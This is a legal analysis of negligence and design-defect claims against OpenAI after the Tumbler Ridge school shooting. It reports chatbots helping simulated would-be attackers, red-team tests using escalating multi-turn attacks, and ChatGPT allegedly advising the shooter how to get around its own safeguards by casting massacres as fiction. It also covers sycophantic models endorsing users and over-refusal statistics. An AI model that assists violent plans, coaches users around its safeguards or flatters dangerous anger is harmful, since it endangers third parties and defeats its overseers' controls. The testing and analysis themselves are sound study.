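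Such a design would catch a man who tells ChatGPT for weeks that he wants to shoot his classmates and then asks an ordinary question about rifles. It would miss someone who never mentions his plan. It could also wrongly stop a novelist drafting a murderer's monologue, or a teenager who keeps returning to violent thoughts because they frighten her. OpenAI could reduce these errors by counting only statements of the user's own intent, though the classifier would then have to distinguish those statements from fiction.

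Ending a conversation is technically easy. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, to five exchanges per conversation because long sessions confused it. But a user can open a new conversation in seconds, so ending one does little unless the software also restricts the account. Ending conversations also cuts off people who need help. When Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, let some of its models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it instructed them not to do so when a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. OpenAI could cite that instruction as evidence that a careful competitor had considered this design and rejected it for the users the families have in mind.

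Under automatic escalation and human review, software searches very large numbers of conversations for warning signs, and trained staff read the few it selects. Reviewers can notice that a "target" is a character in a screenplay, or that several harmless-looking questions are part of a plan. But they also read private conversations, many by people who have done nothing wrong, and they sometimes miss real threats or flag harmless users. Since OpenAI had reviewers in 2025, the plaintiffs need to explain what a better review process would have done differently. If they argue that managers should have followed the reviewers' advice, they are criticising a decision about one account more than a design.

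To keep a banned person out, OpenAI would have to recognise them when they returned. It could match phone numbers, payment cards and devices, and could also require government ID from every user. An ID requirement would be harder to evade, but OpenAI would have to hold identity records for hundreds of millions of people and turn away anyone without ID. It would also have to restrict use of ChatGPT without an account. Matching devices is less intrusive but can block a whole family because of one member's behaviour.

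O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who came back, including people banned for violent activity, but it missed Van Rootselaar's second account. OpenAI found that account only after the authorities had released her name, which suggests that the account contained some detail linking it to her. The public doesn't know whether her first account contained the same detail. If it did, a fairly simple check might have connected the two accounts in 2025.

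For the other proposals, the crucial evidence is in the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the provincial attorney general Niki Sharma's statement that the company would not give them to her government. Until people outside the litigation can read the logs, they can judge whether these designs were possible but have little basis for saying which one would have been triggered, or when.

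### How other chatbots respond to violent users

OpenAI will struggle to argue that nobody knows how to build a chatbot that reliably refuses to help would-be attackers if another company's chatbot already does so. In November and December 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's motive, such as racist language.

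Eight of the ten chatbots helped users plan violent attacks in more than half of their responses, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not, and only Claude consistently discouraged the user, doing so in 76 per cent of responses. ChatGPT helped in 61 per cent of cases, according to Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*. In one exchange, it gave high school campus maps to a user who had shown an interest in school violence.

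This test is useful to the families because it predates the attack and covered people who signalled violent intent. Gizmodo, a technology site, thought the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, which is fair. CCDH campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, and it chose the prompts. By the time of the test, OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, so the 61 per cent probably describes a newer model and doesn't show how GPT-4o would have answered.

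Gizmodo calls Snapchat's My AI a ChatGPT "wrapper", meaning another company's software built around OpenAI's technology. If the same kind of model refused more often in My AI than in ChatGPT, then the instructions and filters around a model can make a large difference. But Snap has also used Google's models, so the two chatbots may not have been running the same kind of model.

Steel and colleagues, at McGill University in Montreal, published a more systematic test in June 2026. They used one AI model to attack ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI. The attacking model began each conversation innocently and worked towards a harmful request, imitating a determined user who knows how to get round a refusal. A separate model, not made by any of the four companies, scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot complied fully.

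The researchers tried to obtain ten kinds of harmful content in English and French, with up to three attempts at each. Of 420 attacks, 145 succeeded. Where they could, they tested both the consumer app and the API, which connects other companies' software to a model and usually has fewer filters.

| Chatbot | Helped would-be attackers (CCDH and CNN, late 2025) | Complied fully through the API (Steel and colleagues, 2026) | Complied fully in the consumer app (Steel and colleagues, 2026) |
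|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 61% | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | under half | 2% | mostly refused |
| Gemini | over half | 62% | 67% |
| Meta AI | 97% | no public API | 5% |

The columns measure different things. CCDH and CNN asked for help with attacks, while the McGill total also includes bullying, self-harm, hatred and intimate images. The McGill researchers used new accounts, so they did not reproduce months of conversation with one person. All the ChatGPT models they tested belonged to the GPT-5 family. The ChatGPT app also ran a different model from the one they tested through the API, so they could not tell whether the app's filters or its model accounted for the lower figure.

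Meta AI's two results look contradictory. In the McGill test, a classifier blocked dangerous requests before the model could answer. Meta may have added or strengthened the classifier after the CCDH test, or the classifier may have recognised the McGill requests more easily than the CCDH ones. If Meta made that change, a large company greatly improved its protection in about half a year without waiting for a better model.

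Steel and colleagues call the gap between companies "a fixable design choice, not a technical limit". Their evidence supports this only in part, because they did not measure how often the chatbots refused harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score. They explain that companies already lose frustrated users when their chatbots are too cautious, whereas no comparable pressure pushes them towards safety. That is a sensible reason for a regulator to concentrate on harmful answers, but a jury weighing risks against benefits would also need to know how the extra safety affected ordinary users. Claude's commercial success suggests that people can live with its refusals, but doesn't show how often it refuses harmless requests.

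### The cost of refusing too much

Researchers call the rejection of harmless requests over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 per cent of them outright. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024), a far larger test of about 80,000 prompts, found that models which rejected more dangerous requests also tended to reject more harmless ones. The Claude models of that time were among the safest and the most prone to over-refusal.

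OpenAI could use these studies to argue that the families' designs would make ChatGPT worse. But the studies are old for this field (Llama 2 came out in 2023). Both also test single messages, so neither gives an error rate for a rule that counts violent statements over several weeks. Such a rule might make fewer mistakes because it would have more information than a model reading one sentence.

In August 2025, alongside GPT-5, OpenAI described a training method called safe completions, which gives a model an alternative to answering in full or refusing. Under the older method, a model learned to judge whether the user's request was acceptable and then either complied or refused. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that depends on the answer instead. The reward falls as the answer becomes more dangerous and rises as it becomes more helpful, and a safer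 alternative can count as helpful. A model trained this way can therefore explain something in general terms while leaving out the steps a person would need to cause harm.

OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier reasoning model. GPT-5 gave safer answers to questions that could be asked for good or bad purposes, its remaining failures were less severe, and people found it more helpful. OpenAI was testing its own models. Because it did not use GPT-4o as the comparison, the result can't show how much safer GPT-4o would have been with the same training.

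Both sides could use this work. OpenAI can say that its researchers found firm refusals brittle and improved safety by moving away from them, which is nearly the opposite of what the families propose. The families can reply that OpenAI found a safer design that also served users better, so safety did not require giving up much usefulness. The method is especially relevant when a killer pretends to be writing a novel, because the model can give both him and a real novelist a frightening scene without a workable plan.

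However, leaving out dangerous details would not stop a chatbot from encouraging someone's anger, because it can tell a furious user that he is right without giving any instructions. To address that, OpenAI would have had to make GPT-4o less sycophantic. The five proposals do not include this change, but the plaintiffs' criticism of the model's agreeable manner clearly implies it.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. They also rated the sycophantic answers more highly. Although the experiments concerned everyday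 conflicts, which are very different from a shooting, they do show an effect on users' attitudes.

OpenAI released a less sycophantic model, GPT-5, in August 2025, six months before the attack. It reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to less than 6 per cent of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with 14.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Later that month OpenAI wrote that it was still working on sycophancy and emotional reliance. The test results are better evidence of a feasible alternative than most of the rival-chatbot results, because they compare GPT-4o with its own successor. They don't establish that OpenAI could have made the same improvement in 2024, and the tests did not specifically concern violent users.

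### Why most alarms would be false

Automatic detection has a problem common to every search for something very rare in a huge population. The following example uses only invented numbers.

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000, or one in a million, are planning an attack. Suppose also that a detector catches 90 per cent of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 900 attackers and miss 100. It would also flag about 1,000,000 people who aren't planning an attack, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct.

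The detector in this example is very good, but most of its flags are false alarms because innocent users outnumber attackers by almost a million to one. For half its flags to be right, it would have to flag fewer than one innocent user in a million, an error rate about 1,100 times lower than it has now.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was nearly 600,000 of its more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025). Most people with such symptoms will never attack anybody, but some will write things that a classifier flags.

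If the software reported every flag to the police, officers would receive a million reports about harmless people. At two hours each, checking these reports would take about 1,100 officers a year of full-time work. Officers would also have to find the 900 real warnings among them. Armed officers would visit some innocent people who had only written a short story or had a bad night, and others would stop telling a chatbot, or anyone, about violent thoughts. A malicious person could also type threats into somebody else's account to send the police to the account's owner.

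Interrupting a chat burdens an innocent user much less than a police visit does. The software could ask the user to rephrase, decline to give a dangerous detail or suggest a crisis line, and an innocent user could then carry on. A million interruptions are therefore tolerable, but a million police visits are not. Interruptions also achieve less, however, because a determined attacker can go elsewhere. Locking people out of their accounts falls between the two.

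Human review would increase the share of flags that are correct. If reviewers dismissed 99 per cent of the false flags and kept 90 per cent of the true ones, 810 attackers and about 10,000 other people would remain, so roughly one case in 13 would be right. At ten minutes a case, the work would take fewer than a hundred reviewers a year. A second, more careful investigation could increase that share further before anyone called the police.

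The million false alarms are thus a strong argument against automatic police reports, but a weak one against reporting Van Rootselaar, because human reviewers had read her account. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria if it discovered it today.

Even careful referrals worry some people. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, reported that many users were furious when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might report threats to the police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that governments should require AI companies to disclose how they handle such cases rather than report more of them to the police. If companies published how many accounts they flag, review and refer, a jury would at least have real numbers instead of invented ones.

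### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote to Solomon sixteen days after the attack, two days after he and other ministers met OpenAI. Much of her letter concerns OpenAI's dealings with the police. Under the revised criteria, OpenAI could refer a case to them even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental-health and behavioural experts would help assess difficult cases, and OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian law enforcement. After another meeting in early March, Solomon said Altman had also agreed to include Canadian mental-health and legal experts in OpenAI's safety office.

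Other promises in the letter come closer to the families' proposed designs. OpenAI promised to get better at finding banned users who return, to periodically review how sensitive its violence detectors should be, and to direct distressed users to local services. It did not promise firmer refusals. O'Leary wrote that ChatGPT should emphasise de-escalation when a user is distressed or pursuing something prohibited.

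OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published the evening before the April suits, adds that a ban may extend to a person's other accounts. The company said it had also made ChatGPT better at recognising warning signs spread across a long conversation or several conversations. It planned to let adults name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI would notify when the user might need support.

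In May, OpenAI explained how it was connecting those warning signs. Its software writes short "safety summaries" of worrying earlier exchanges and gives them to the model when they become relevant. OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 52 per cent in cases of harm to others when the signs were spread across several conversations. Within a single long conversation, according to the news site NeuronFeed, they improved by 16 per cent for harm to others and 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm.

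These percentages do not measure the share of replies that remained unsafe, and they concern a model much newer than GPT-4o. The small improvement within long conversations is still notable because the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's safeguards wore away in such conversations. OpenAI may have found this problem hard to solve in 2026 as well.

### Whether the jury could hear about the changes

The families would like to tell the jury that OpenAI fixed ChatGPT after people died, but Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits this. Under the rule's text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning by pointing to later measures that would have made the injury less likely. Without this rule, a company might delay a repair for fear that jurors would treat it as an admission of fault.

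Federal appeals courts once disagreed about whether the rule covered product liability. The committee responsible for the rules set out to settle the matter in 1993, according to Stephenson's *Alone and Out of Excuses*, and since 1997 the text has expressly covered product defects. California's courts take a different view. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), a case about a vehicle's gearbox, the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs use a later design change to support a strict liability claim. But the Tumbler Ridge families are in federal court, so Judge Corley would ordinarily apply the federal rule even to a claim under California law.

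Rule 407 excludes only measures that a company took after the injury, as a North Dakota Courts note on the state's version of the rule explains. GPT-5, safe completions and the reported reduction in sycophancy all date from August 2025, so the rule should not keep them out. The safety summaries from May 2026 fall within the rule if the families offer them to prove a defect.

The looser criteria for police referrals are harder to date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun working with experts on them "several months ago", which must mean before the attack. She did not say when they took effect, and OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked. If OpenAI adopted the criteria before 10 February, Rule 407 would not exclude them.

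Courts also disagree about what counts as a measure because the rule doesn't define the term, as McQuillan (2023) points out in *Limiting Limited Liability*. O'Leary's promise to improve the detection of returning users looks like part of a remedy. But her statement that the existing system had missed Van Rootselaar's second account describes how the system performed before the attack, and the families have a good argument that the rule doesn't cover it.

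The families can use even a later change for some other purposes. If OpenAI disputes that a safer design was feasible, they can cite its own later design. They might also use a change to contradict a witness who claimed that nobody could have improved GPT-4o. OpenAI can avoid much of this by conceding that it could have built a stricter chatbot and arguing that the strictness would have harmed other users. In *Gauthier v. AMF* (1986), the Ninth Circuit held that a snow thrower maker had not disputed feasibility merely by arguing about the drawbacks of added safety devices, so it excluded evidence that the company had later fitted them.

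Rule 407 does not protect OpenAI in the same way from evidence about its competitors. The Ninth Circuit held in *Pau v. Yosemite Park* (1991) that the rule covers a defendant's own measures, not those of someone outside the case. The families could therefore try to show how Claude answered violent users in late 2025. They would need an expert to explain the tests and defend the comparison with GPT-4o, and OpenAI could ask how many harmless users Claude had turned away.

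## Negligent design and the duty to people who never used ChatGPT

The sixth cause of action, negligent design, is about OpenAI's conduct, whereas the seventh, strict liability, is about whether ChatGPT was defective. For the negligence claim, a jury would decide whether a reasonably careful company would have designed and released GPT-4o as OpenAI did. Evidence of how competitors built their chatbots is therefore relevant to this claim too, but it wouldn't settle the question, because a whole industry can be careless.

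Negligence is in some ways harder for the families to prove than a design defect under the risk-benefit test, where OpenAI might have to justify its design and jurors could use hindsight. In negligence, the families carry the burden of proof throughout, and the jury judges OpenAI by what it knew or should have known at the time. That standard also makes OpenAI's internal records central to the claim. An email warning that GPT-4o encouraged angry users, if one exists, could decide the case.

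The sixth cause of action also doesn't depend on ChatGPT being a product, as the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube illustrates. But the families must show that OpenAI owed a duty of care to people who had never used ChatGPT. That is a question of law, so Judge Corley would decide it.

### Whether negligence requires a defect

On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court made negligence a less useful alternative to strict liability. The plaintiffs had taken TDF, an HIV drug made by Gilead Sciences, and said it had damaged their kidneys, bones or teeth. They conceded that TDF was not defective, but alleged that Gilead had invented a safer and equally effective drug, TAF, and delayed it for years to protect its profits.

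Groban (2026), writing for the majority in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*, rejected the claim. He wrote that plaintiffs who allege negligent design must still prove that the manufacturer's negligence produced a defective product. He doubted that a drug company could be liable for its development decisions when the drug it sold had no defect, but he left open whether negligence always requires a defect. He held that policy reasons ruled out a duty to speed up development of a drug still in early trials, even if negligence does not always require a defect.

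The Tumbler Ridge families allege that ChatGPT was defective, so *Gilead* does not bar their negligent-design claim at the outset. But if a jury found that ChatGPT was a product with a sound design, that claim would probably fail along with the strict-liability claim.

If Corley accepts OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product, it is less clear whether the families must prove a defect. Groban was interpreting law about manufacturers and their products, so the families can argue that the defect requirement does not apply to a service and that OpenAI owed the ordinary duty of care. OpenAI could reply that a service provider shouldn't owe strangers more than a manufacturer does. *Gilead* does not settle this, and if OpenAI wins the product argument, the negligence claim may become simpler for the families.

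The decision also gives the families a reason to be careful about arguing that OpenAI should have released GPT-5, its less sycophantic model, sooner, because that argument would resemble the one Gilead's patients made. They would do better to cite GPT-5 as evidence that GPT-4o was defective. The comparison with drugs is imperfect, though, because TAF needed years of trials and a regulator's approval, whereas OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days.

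### Creating a risk and failing to prevent one

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, even if the injured person is not a customer. A chatbot company can owe care to people who have never opened its app, just as a driver owes care to pedestrians.

This general duty applies to people who create a risk. Someone who fails to protect a stranger from a danger that another person created usually owes no duty, even if a phone call would have been enough. The California Supreme Court applied this distinction in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), in which three athletes sued two sports organisations for failing to protect them from a coach who had sexually abused them as teenagers. The court held that a defendant who did not create the danger has a duty to protect only if there is a special relationship, or some comparable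 reason. The sport's governing body had such a relationship with the coach because it could control his conduct. The claim against the US Olympic Committee failed because it had no such relationship with him.

The two main accusations against OpenAI fall on different sides of this line. In the design claim, the families allege that OpenAI created a risk by building and running a system that made a dangerous person more dangerous. In the reporting claim, they allege that it failed to prevent a risk, because it learned of a danger and did not tell the police.

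OpenAI can argue that the design claim is also about omissions, since the families complain that ChatGPT did not refuse, end conversations or keep a banned user out. But Groban, quoting *USA Taekwondo*, says courts should consider whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm". A driver who fails to brake, for example, created the risk by driving. The families can likewise say that OpenAI created a risk by running a chatbot without adequate safeguards.

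The logs could matter a great deal here. According to The Canadian Press, *Mother Jones* cited unnamed sources who said that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device Van Rootselaar 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fictional. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it merely failed to intervene. If ChatGPT mostly listened, the company could argue that her victims were no worse off than if she had kept a diary.

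California law allows claims against a company whose words led a member of its audience to endanger a stranger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the area. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the risk. *Weirum* is a useful precedent for the families, but it differs from their case because the station had urged its listeners to hurry and the teenagers did not intend to kill anyone.

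### The Rowland factors

A court can make an exception to the general duty of care even for a defendant who created a risk. To decide whether to do so, it weighs factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest injured his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host knew about but hadn't mentioned. Some factors concern the link between the conduct and the injury: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it. The others concern policy and include moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance.

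Judges apply these factors to a category of cases rather than to the particular defendant, so whether an exemption seems justified depends largely on how Corley describes the category. OpenAI would presumably describe it as companies whose customers commit crimes after using a general-purpose tool. The families would presumably describe it as companies whose chatbots encourage or assist users who have revealed violent intentions. An exemption looks much more reasonable for OpenAI's category than for the families'.

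**Foreseeability** probably favours the families. OpenAI had described this kind of risk in its Model Spec by April 2025. That December, according to Courthouse News, First County Bank sued OpenAI as executor of the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg. So OpenAI had notice of an alleged link between ChatGPT and a killing two months before Tumbler Ridge, though not when it launched GPT-4o in 2024.

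OpenAI has a better argument on the closeness of the connection. In *Gilead*, the patients' injuries depended on trial results, regulators and doctors, and Groban thought the connection too speculative. At Tumbler Ridge, it depended on one person's decision to commit murder. However, Groban was concerned with decisions independent of the company's conduct, and the families say ChatGPT influenced Van Rootselaar's decision. Corley may be reluctant to settle that dispute before anyone has heard evidence.

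Moral blame requires more than ordinary carelessness. Groban lists circumstances that can establish it, including actual knowledge of a hidden danger, a financial benefit from the risk and greater control over it. OpenAI had nearly all the control over GPT-4o, and the people at the school had none. Certainty of injury is beyond question for the bereaved and the wounded. It could be harder to establish for some of the witnesses who sued in September, because courts apply this factor mainly when emotional distress is the only injury claimed.

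OpenAI's strongest policy argument may be that a duty would be too burdensome. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), a woman caught COVID-19 from her husband, who had allegedly been infected at work. The California Supreme Court found the harm foreseeable but refused to make employers liable to workers' families for such infections, partly because almost any business could have faced such claims. A duty to anyone a ChatGPT user might hurt would also be very broad, and OpenAI could respond by refusing more requests and reading more private conversations.

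Corley could limit the duty without abolishing it. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that people exposed to asbestos fibres from a worker's clothes could sue only if they lived in the worker's household. A comparable rule for chatbots might limit the duty to physical injuries caused by users who had clearly revealed an intention to hurt someone. The families' claim could meet that test if Van Rootselaar revealed such an intention in the logged chats.

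### The therapist's duty

The reporting claim needs a special relationship, and the best-known Californian example is the one between a psychotherapist and a patient. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a University of California hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her.

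In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), Justice Tobriner, who later wrote *Barker*, held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens, for example by warning the victim or telling the police. The duty came from the therapist's relationship with the patient, so the therapist could owe it to a woman he had never met.

Mark Stacey applied the same reasoning to OpenAI in the October filing that McIntyre describes. The April plaintiffs had already alleged that ChatGPT "engaged in the practice of psychology without licensure", according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026). They cite a July 2025 podcast in which Altman said that people, especially the young, use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach".

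Altman's remark shows that OpenAI knew how people were using ChatGPT, but not that the law should treat the company as a therapist. In the same conversation, he noted that the law protects the confidentiality of talks with a therapist but not of talks with ChatGPT, and he thought this should change.

OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but it is a weak answer to an accusation of practising without a licence. Tobriner also based the duty on the relationship rather than on a licence.

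OpenAI has better support in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). The parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counselled him, and the California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to prevent a suicide. If pastors who knew the man personally had no such duty, a judge may hesitate to impose a similar one on a company with hundreds of millions of users. The families can answer that *Nally* concerned suicide, not a threat to others, and that OpenAI's own staff had allegedly identified the danger.

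Even a licensed therapist might not have been liable for staying silent. A California statute now limits the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood but had not named one. He killed a child within a day, and the California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents. It is not publicly known whether Van Rootselaar identified the school or anyone in it before OpenAI closed her first account.

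In *Tarasoff*, the campus police also knew of Poddar's threat, but Tobriner held that they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or with him. OpenAI can use this holding to argue that knowing about a danger is not enough to create a duty. The reporting claim therefore looks weaker than the design claim under current law, although its facts are more shocking.

### How the two claims affect each other

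Even if Corley dismissed the reporting claim, OpenAI could be liable for making Van Rootselaar more dangerous. A pharmacist who overhears a customer threaten his wife may have no duty to call the police, but must still take care before selling him poison.

The June 2025 flag could remain in the case as evidence for the design claim. If the plaintiffs' account is right, OpenAI knew then that at least one user was discussing plans for gun violence with ChatGPT, and it continued to run GPT-4o. The flag cannot show what the company knew when it designed the model a year earlier, so the families would have to argue that OpenAI was negligent both in releasing GPT-4o and in continuing to offer it without better safeguards.

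Other flagged accounts could strengthen that argument. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a California lawsuit by a woman whose stalker used ChatGPT. She alleges that OpenAI once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but did not warn anyone named in his chats. Like the Tumbler Ridge families, she pleads negligent design. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes her allegation that OpenAI designed GPT-4o "in a manner that prioritized engagement over safety".

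The families need evidence that OpenAI knew about the risk of harm to others. According to Daily Journal, when Judge Seeborg refused to pause the Soelberg case, he observed that what defendants know about this risk may differ from what they know about the risk of self-harm. He was discussing failure to warn, but the distinction also applies to negligent design. Adam Raine's death is good evidence that OpenAI should have worried about suicidal teenagers, but weaker evidence that it should have expected a massacre.

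Evidence about the design can also help the reporting claim. If OpenAI knew that banned users came back and that its safeguards weakened in long conversations, closing an account was a less adequate response. If ChatGPT had already strengthened Van Rootselaar's violent intentions, the families could argue that OpenAI had helped create the danger it failed to report, and that they therefore don't need to prove a special relationship.

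But the claims are also in tension. The more certain OpenAI's reviewers were in June 2025 that she would hurt someone, the more easily the company can argue that nothing ChatGPT wrote afterwards made a difference. The families would then have to show that ChatGPT had influenced her before the flag or made her more dangerous afterwards.

### A gun maker and another mass shooting

On 1 July 1993, Gian Luigi Ferri shot dead eight people and wounded six in an office tower at 101 California Street in San Francisco, then killed himself. He used two semi-automatic pistols made by Navegar. Survivors and relatives sued the company for negligence, arguing that it should never have sold the public a weapon so well suited to mass killing and with so little legitimate civilian use.

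The plaintiffs in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001) lost in the California Supreme Court because of a 1983 statute, not because gun makers owe no duty to their customers' victims. The statute prevented courts from finding a gun defective on the ground that its benefits did not outweigh its potential to injure people. The plaintiffs said they were suing over Navegar's conduct, not a defect, but the majority said their claim still required a jury to weigh the gun's risks against its benefits, which the statute did not allow.

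California repealed the statute the following year and amended section 1714 to make explicit that the duty of ordinary care covers the design, distribution and marketing of firearms. In 2005 Congress passed a law that blocks many suits against gun makers over crimes committed with their products. Neither the repealed California statute nor the federal law covers chatbots, so *Merrill* gives OpenAI no immunity.

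Another part of *Merrill* survives, and Groban cites it as authority that a negligent-design claim requires a defective product. OpenAI can therefore use the case to argue that the families must meet one of the defect tests whatever they call their claim. It can also point out that Navegar made the guns fired at 101 California Street, whereas ChatGPT was not the weapon at Tumbler Ridge. The families can answer that ChatGPT, unlike a gun, can discuss with its user whom to shoot.

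### Product warnings and Sam Altman

A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn people about a danger in its product. According to Groban, a negligence claim of this kind requires that the manufacturer knew or had reason to know of the danger, had no reason to think users would recognise it, and failed to take reasonable care to warn them. OpenAI could have told users that ChatGPT tends to agree with them and that its safeguards may weaken in long conversations.

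Such a warning seems unlikely to have stopped Van Rootselaar, who may have liked a chatbot that agreed with her. A warning to parents is more promising, since a parent might have looked at the conversations or sought help. The families would have to show that someone would probably have read the warning and acted on it.

Altman is himself a defendant. A chief executive is not liable for everything his company does, but in California an officer is personally liable for wrongs that he commits, directs or takes part in. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a housing association ordered a resident to disconnect lights she had installed because of local crime, and an intruder then attacked her in the dark. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally because she alleged that they knew of the danger and had made the decision themselves.

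For the design claim, the families would need similar evidence that Altman approved GPT-4o's release or weakened its safeguards despite knowing the risk. First County Bank alleges that he personally overrode safety objections before the launch. For the reporting claim, they would need to show that he took part in the decision about Van Rootselaar's account. His apology in April 2026 does not show that he had heard of her in June 2025.

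## Whether the design caused the attack

Even if a jury decides that GPT-4o was defective, or that OpenAI designed it carelessly, the families must still prove under California law that the design contributed to the attack. OpenAI can then try to prove that Van Rootselaar's crime was a superseding cause, a later act so hard to foresee that it relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. It can also try to prove that she misused ChatGPT in a way nobody could reasonably have expected.

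The April plaintiffs filed their complaints without having read the conversations. They allege the key link between ChatGPT and the attack "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but can't yet prove it. In *Soo Park v. Thompson* (2017), the Ninth Circuit accepted such pleading where the defendant holds the relevant facts. OpenAI had the logs, so the complaints probably won't be dismissed for relying on that phrase, but the plaintiffs would need evidence of the link to persuade a jury.

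### What the conversations reportedly contain

*Mother Jones* published Mark Follman's account of the conversations, the first detailed one, on 24 September 2026. Follman told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT history and had spoken to several people who knew about the matter (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

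According to paNOW's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), which summarises Follman's article, OpenAI closed the shooter's first account because she had asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a famous shopping mall. When she told ChatGPT about the ban on her second account, it explained what had caused the ban and then reportedly helped her get past its safeguards. ChatGPT sometimes refused or pushed back, but Follman says she got around the refusals.

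The two accounts also reportedly contained talk of firearms, explosives and becoming notorious, along with long fantasies about mass killing. She uploaded graphic images of violence and self-harm. Harrison Dupré (2026) writes in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that the violent conversations went on for months. On the day of the attack, her last exchanges with ChatGPT were about school shootings.

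Follman saw only part of the history and did not disclose his sources, and a journalist writing about a massacre will naturally pick the worst exchanges. In a record of thousands of messages, a few dozen terrible answers could be typical of ChatGPT's responses to her or lapses among many refusals, and the difference matters a great deal to a design claim.

OpenAI has not given its own version. It did not respond to The Canadian Press' requests for comment, according to paNOW, and Follman told CTV that it declined to answer any of his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. Companies often stay silent during litigation, so OpenAI's silence doesn't confirm the article. Judge Corley remarked that press coverage had already made many of the communications public, which suggests that the published excerpts are genuine, although she was ruling on secrecy, not accuracy.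 The logs were due out on 8 December, so on 6 December the public had no unsealed text to check the excerpts against.

The police presumably know more. OpenAI gave them the shooter's second account after discovering it, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). An RCMP spokesman said in September that every company had complied with the force's requests for information. If the RCMP publishes a finding on motive, that finding may be the best independent evidence about ChatGPT's part in the attack.

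### Which model wrote the answers

The April complaints name GPT-4o as the defective product, but no public source identifies the model behind either account. The dates narrow the possibilities.

| Period | Default model in ChatGPT | Van Rootselaar's account |
|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2025 | GPT-4o | First account, until OpenAI closed it |
| June to 7 August 2025 | GPT-4o | Second account, if she had already opened it |
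| 7 August 2025 to 10 February 2026 | GPT-5 and its successors | Second account |

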